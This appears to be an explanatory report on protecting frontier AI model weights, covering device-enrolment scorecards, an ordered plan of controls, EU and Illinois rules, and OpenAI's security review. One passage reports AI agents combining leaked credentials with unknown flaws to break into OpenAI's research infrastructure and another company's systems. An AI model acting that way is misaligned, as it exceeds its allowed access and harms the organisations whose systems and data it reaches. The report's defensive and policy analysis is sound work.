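Three refusals in three attempts are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63 per cent. Thirty refusals in a row lower that limit to about 10 per cent, and 300 lower it to about 1 per cent. A script can easily make 300 attempts, but they have to cover different laptops, browsers and ways of logging in. These include single sign-on, where some of Report URI's sessions were never bound.

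AI agents can help search for routes. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026), OpenAI has models search its systems for excessive permissions and unintended connections. The article also says that agents in the July incident combined leaked credentials with previously unknown flaws to get into OpenAI's research infrastructure and another company's systems. OpenAI advises other organisations to begin with read-only scans. For the fourth test, an agent could propose routes from the permission map, and a person could try them.

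### A scorecard for the invented laboratory

Suppose the invented laboratory has 2,000 devices and has enrolled 98 per cent of them in its device checks, leaving 40 unenrolled. Suppose also that it hasn't yet put its weights behind restricted interfaces, so 35 people (the 30 readers and the five identity provider administrators) can still reach the checkpoints, each using one device.

If the 40 devices were a random selection, there would be about an even chance that at least one belonged to those 35 people. The selection is unlikely to be random. Researchers with unusual workloads often have unusual machines, and administrators can grant themselves exceptions. Say seven of the 40 belong to the 35, two of them to administrators. The scorecard might then look like this:

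| Measure | Whole company | On a route to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled devices | 1,960 of 2,000 (98%) | 28 of 35 (80%) |
| Devices with bound sessions | 1,800 of 2,000 (90%) | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Services that end a revoked session in time | 36 of 40 (90%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Test intrusions that a person noticed within an hour | 14 of 20 (70%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Routes by which one person obtained the decoy | Not applicable | 2 of 12 |

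The laboratory has failed because one person can take the weights by either of two routes, and an intruder needs only one. The four percentages in the middle column average 87, which looks respectable but hides this failure.

A manager who rewards staff for raising average coverage can also lead them to enrol the wrong machines. If they enrol the 33 ordinary laptops, coverage rises to 99.65 per cent while the seven dangerous devices remain unenrolled. If they enrol those seven instead, coverage rises only to 98.35 per cent, but every device that can reach the weights is enrolled.

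The scorecard should still include the company-wide figure. A poisoned package can reach any machine that installs it, so an attacker has far fewer chances with 40 unprotected machines than with 2,000. Ordinary laptops also hold code and training techniques.

Both columns leave out devices that the company doesn't know about. The LastPass engineer's home computer wouldn't have appeared in any count of company laptops, so the intruder would still have reached the vault even if enrolment had been 100 per cent. A safer measure is the share of last month's successful logins to the weight store, the repository and the identity provider that came with valid proof of an enrolled device. A successful login from an unenrolled home computer would lower that share.

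### An order of work for a small team

Suppose three engineers have three months, and the laboratory already requires hardware security keys at login. The four cases compared earlier give some idea of what each control would have achieved:

| Control | Hacktron | TanStack | CircleCI | Ding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | Less code to read | Signing keys out of reach | Fewer accounts that open production | Fewer files to copy |
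| Tokens that work at one service only | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Minimum age for new packages | No effect | Stops it | No known effect | No effect |
| Bound sessions and device checks | Help only if they cover tokens at outside services | No effect on malware already on the laptop | Stop the copied cookie | No effect |
| New proof of identity before sensitive actions | Doesn't stop code reading | Doesn't stop code reading | Blocks new production tokens | No effect |
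| Limits and alerts on outgoing data | Little effect | Little effect, because credentials are tiny | Possibly an earlier warning | Could have revealed the uploads |

The entries are inferences from the published facts, and they suggest this order:

1. **Week 1: settings.** Set a minimum package age on every device, and list the outside services that accept company logins and restrict their tokens. Each change would have stopped one of the cases outright, and neither needs a new system.
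2. **Weeks 1 to 4: permissions.** Map the routes to the weights, the identity provider and the signing keys, and remove links that nobody needs. This is the only control that would have limited the damage in all four cases, including the one with a dishonest employee.
3. **Weeks 5 to 8: the people who remain on the map.** Give them managed devices and bound sessions, require a tap before anyone creates a credential, and require a second person for copies of the weights and changes to the rules.
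4. **Weeks 9 to 12: outgoing data and alarms.** Cap the total that can leave the weight store, watch for bulk reads and uploads to personal accounts, plant decoys, and run the five tests again.

Company-wide device binding, signed research code and confidential computing come later because each takes more than three months or depends on products that aren't ready. The permission work comes before the device work because the map shows whose devices matter most. In the invented laboratory, that means fixing 35 devices instead of 2,000.

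No intruder in these cases is known to have reached model weights, so the cases provide little evidence about the controls closest to the weights. A laboratory that ranked controls only by past incidents would leave those until last, even though a copied weight file is the one loss it can't undo. If a laboratory's weight store can send data to the internet at full speed, the laboratory should put a crude cap on that connection in the first week.

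### What the EU requires

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to the most capable general-purpose models, those that could cause harm on a wide scale. A developer that signs it must set a "Security Goal" naming the attackers its defences are meant to withstand. These must include outsiders who don't work for a government, as well as insiders. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to secure their models.

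An appendix lists the measures, among them:

- a secure register of every device and location that stores weights
- an alert if anyone copies weights to an unmanaged device
- a check, at least every six months, of which people and programs may use the weights
- limits on the output of interfaces that reach the weights, and on how many people can use less protected ones
- "frequent red-teaming", in which testers play the attacker
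- periodic integrity tests of staff, as a check on insider threats

The list includes multi-factor authentication and zero trust, but it doesn't mention stolen session tokens, a time limit for revocation or approval by a second person. A laboratory could probably implement every item and still fail the first, second and fourth tests. The detailed protections cover unreleased weights, but there are none comparable for source code or training techniques.

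Developers can replace a listed measure with another that meets the same objective, and they need an outside security review only if their own expertise is inadequate. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one that anybody can download.

A signatory describes its security measures in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report has to explain how the measures meet the Security Goal and how far they follow guidance such as RAND's. It also includes any outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. The signatory normally submits the full report by the time the model goes on sale, and it updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

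The code is voluntary, but the law behind it, the EU's AI Act, requires developers of these models to protect them and their physical infrastructure against cyber threats. That duty began in August 2025 for new models, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the code's signatories. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

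#### The requests of August 2026

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests for information to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. The earlier date fits better because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on August 26.

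Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission mainly wants to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' security recommendations. She didn't name the developers that received the request, and said that some didn't get one because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

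In October, Arab 48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies on safety and security from more than 30 companies. That number probably belongs to a separate set of requests about copyright, since Euractiv and Mondaq both report it for those. A request doesn't mean the Commission has found that a company broke the law.

Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the provider of a general-purpose model "shall supply the information requested", even though the requests were titled "Simple request for information". *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to comply. Euractiv reports that the Commission can send a second request to a company that ignores the first, and that the company then risks a fine. For certain AI systems, however, Mondaq explains that companies may leave simple requests unanswered.

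The Commission can also examine a model itself, under detailed rules in force since August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access to weights and the infrastructure that hosts them. This access can match or exceed what the company's employees have. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging of the Commission's evaluators, as far as the evaluation's confidentiality requires.

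That second power creates a security problem. An evaluator with an employee's access is another person whose session an intruder could hijack, and the missing logs would help the intruder. The regulation requires outside experts to commit to their own security protocols. A laboratory could also ask to keep its cap on outgoing data, which works without a record of what the evaluator did. The rules concern evaluations of models, and it isn't clear that the Commission could use them to test how a company handles sessions.

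### Audits under US state law

Illinois is the first US state to require independent safety audits of frontier AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The governor signed the law in early July 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must publish a safety framework, including how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer", according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

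From January 1, 2028, developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no equivalent in the California and New York laws, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as sharing the same basic template.

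Latham & Watkins calls this a compliance audit. If the auditor mainly checks whether a developer followed its own framework, a developer that promises "appropriate" access controls will pass more easily than one that promises to end revoked sessions within five minutes. The law could therefore reward vague frameworks. The summary on BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, mentions rules on publishing audit results, so outsiders should eventually be able to see how specific the audits are.

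The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, compared with 3 per cent or more under the EU's rules.

Developers will also have to report some intrusions. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, which describes the bill before the governor signed it, lists unauthorised access to model weights among the reportable incidents and gives a normal deadline of 72 hours. Theft of source code alone is reportable only if it signals a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

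| Requirement | Is it binding? | Who sees the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: protect the most capable models and their infrastructure | Yes | The Commission |
| EU Code of Practice: the detailed security measures | No; developers choose whether to sign | The AI Office, through the Model Report |
| The Commission's requests for information on general-purpose models | Yes | The Commission |
| Illinois: a published framework that covers unreleased weights | Yes, from January 2027 | The public sees the framework |
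| Illinois: a yearly independent audit | Yes, from January 2028, for the largest developers | The auditor, and the public as far as the publication rules allow |

### What OpenAI disclosed about its own review

OpenAI assigned a quarter of its production engineers to the security review that followed the Hugging Face attack and Hacktron's intrusion. According to Mint, Greg Brockman said the engineers were told, "Sorry, all your projects are on hold. You are now defending." They found and fixed "serious issues," which he didn't describe.

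Help Net Security's August account of OpenAI's plans gives more detail. It reports that AI systems at OpenAI sort almost all security alerts before an analyst sees any, that some alerts trigger limited automatic responses, and that people still make the high-impact decisions. It gives no results, such as the share of real intrusions that the sorting misses. Brockman also said that one of OpenAI's products found 13 security issues on his personal website in about 15 minutes, but a demonstration on a small site is little evidence of how the product would perform on a training cluster.

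Outsiders can verify almost none of this. The 25 per cent figure measures effort, and OpenAI hasn't said how many engineers that was or how long they spent on the work. "Serious" could mean a route to the weights or a flaw in an internal web page. Even a long list of repaired flaws would be hard to interpret, because it could result from a thorough search or from weak defences at the start. With OpenAI's permission, Hacktron could at least retry its own route and report whether it is closed.

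There is a way to estimate what a search has missed. Two teams look for flaws separately, and the company counts how many both of them found. If the first finds *a* flaws, the second finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *a* × *b* / *m*

Suppose engineers find 20 serious flaws and an AI system finds 15. If ten flaws are on both lists, the estimated total is 30. The lists contain 25 different flaws, so about five remain undiscovered. If only three are on both lists, the estimated total is 100, and about 68 remain undiscovered. The true total is probably higher in both cases, because both teams tend to miss the same hard-to-find flaws. OpenAI already has engineers and AI models looking for weaknesses, so it could make this calculation if the two worked independently.

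Outsiders comparing companies' defences have to start from what the companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares developers' published measures with the EU code's commitments, and its entry on security cites the ASL-3 standard under which Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. This kind of comparison can identify missing commitments, but it can't show whether attackers still have a way in.

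A laboratory could publish a few test results without helping an intruder:

- the number of people who can obtain the weights alone
- the longest time a revoked session survived at any service on a route to the weights
- the share of logins to those services that came with proof of an enrolled device
- the share of test intrusions that a person noticed within an hour
- the number of serious flaws still open after 90 days

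These figures would be most useful if an outside tester chose what to test and produced them. A laboratory that sets the scope itself may leave out the part an intruder would use, as OpenAI's bounty programme did with the forum.
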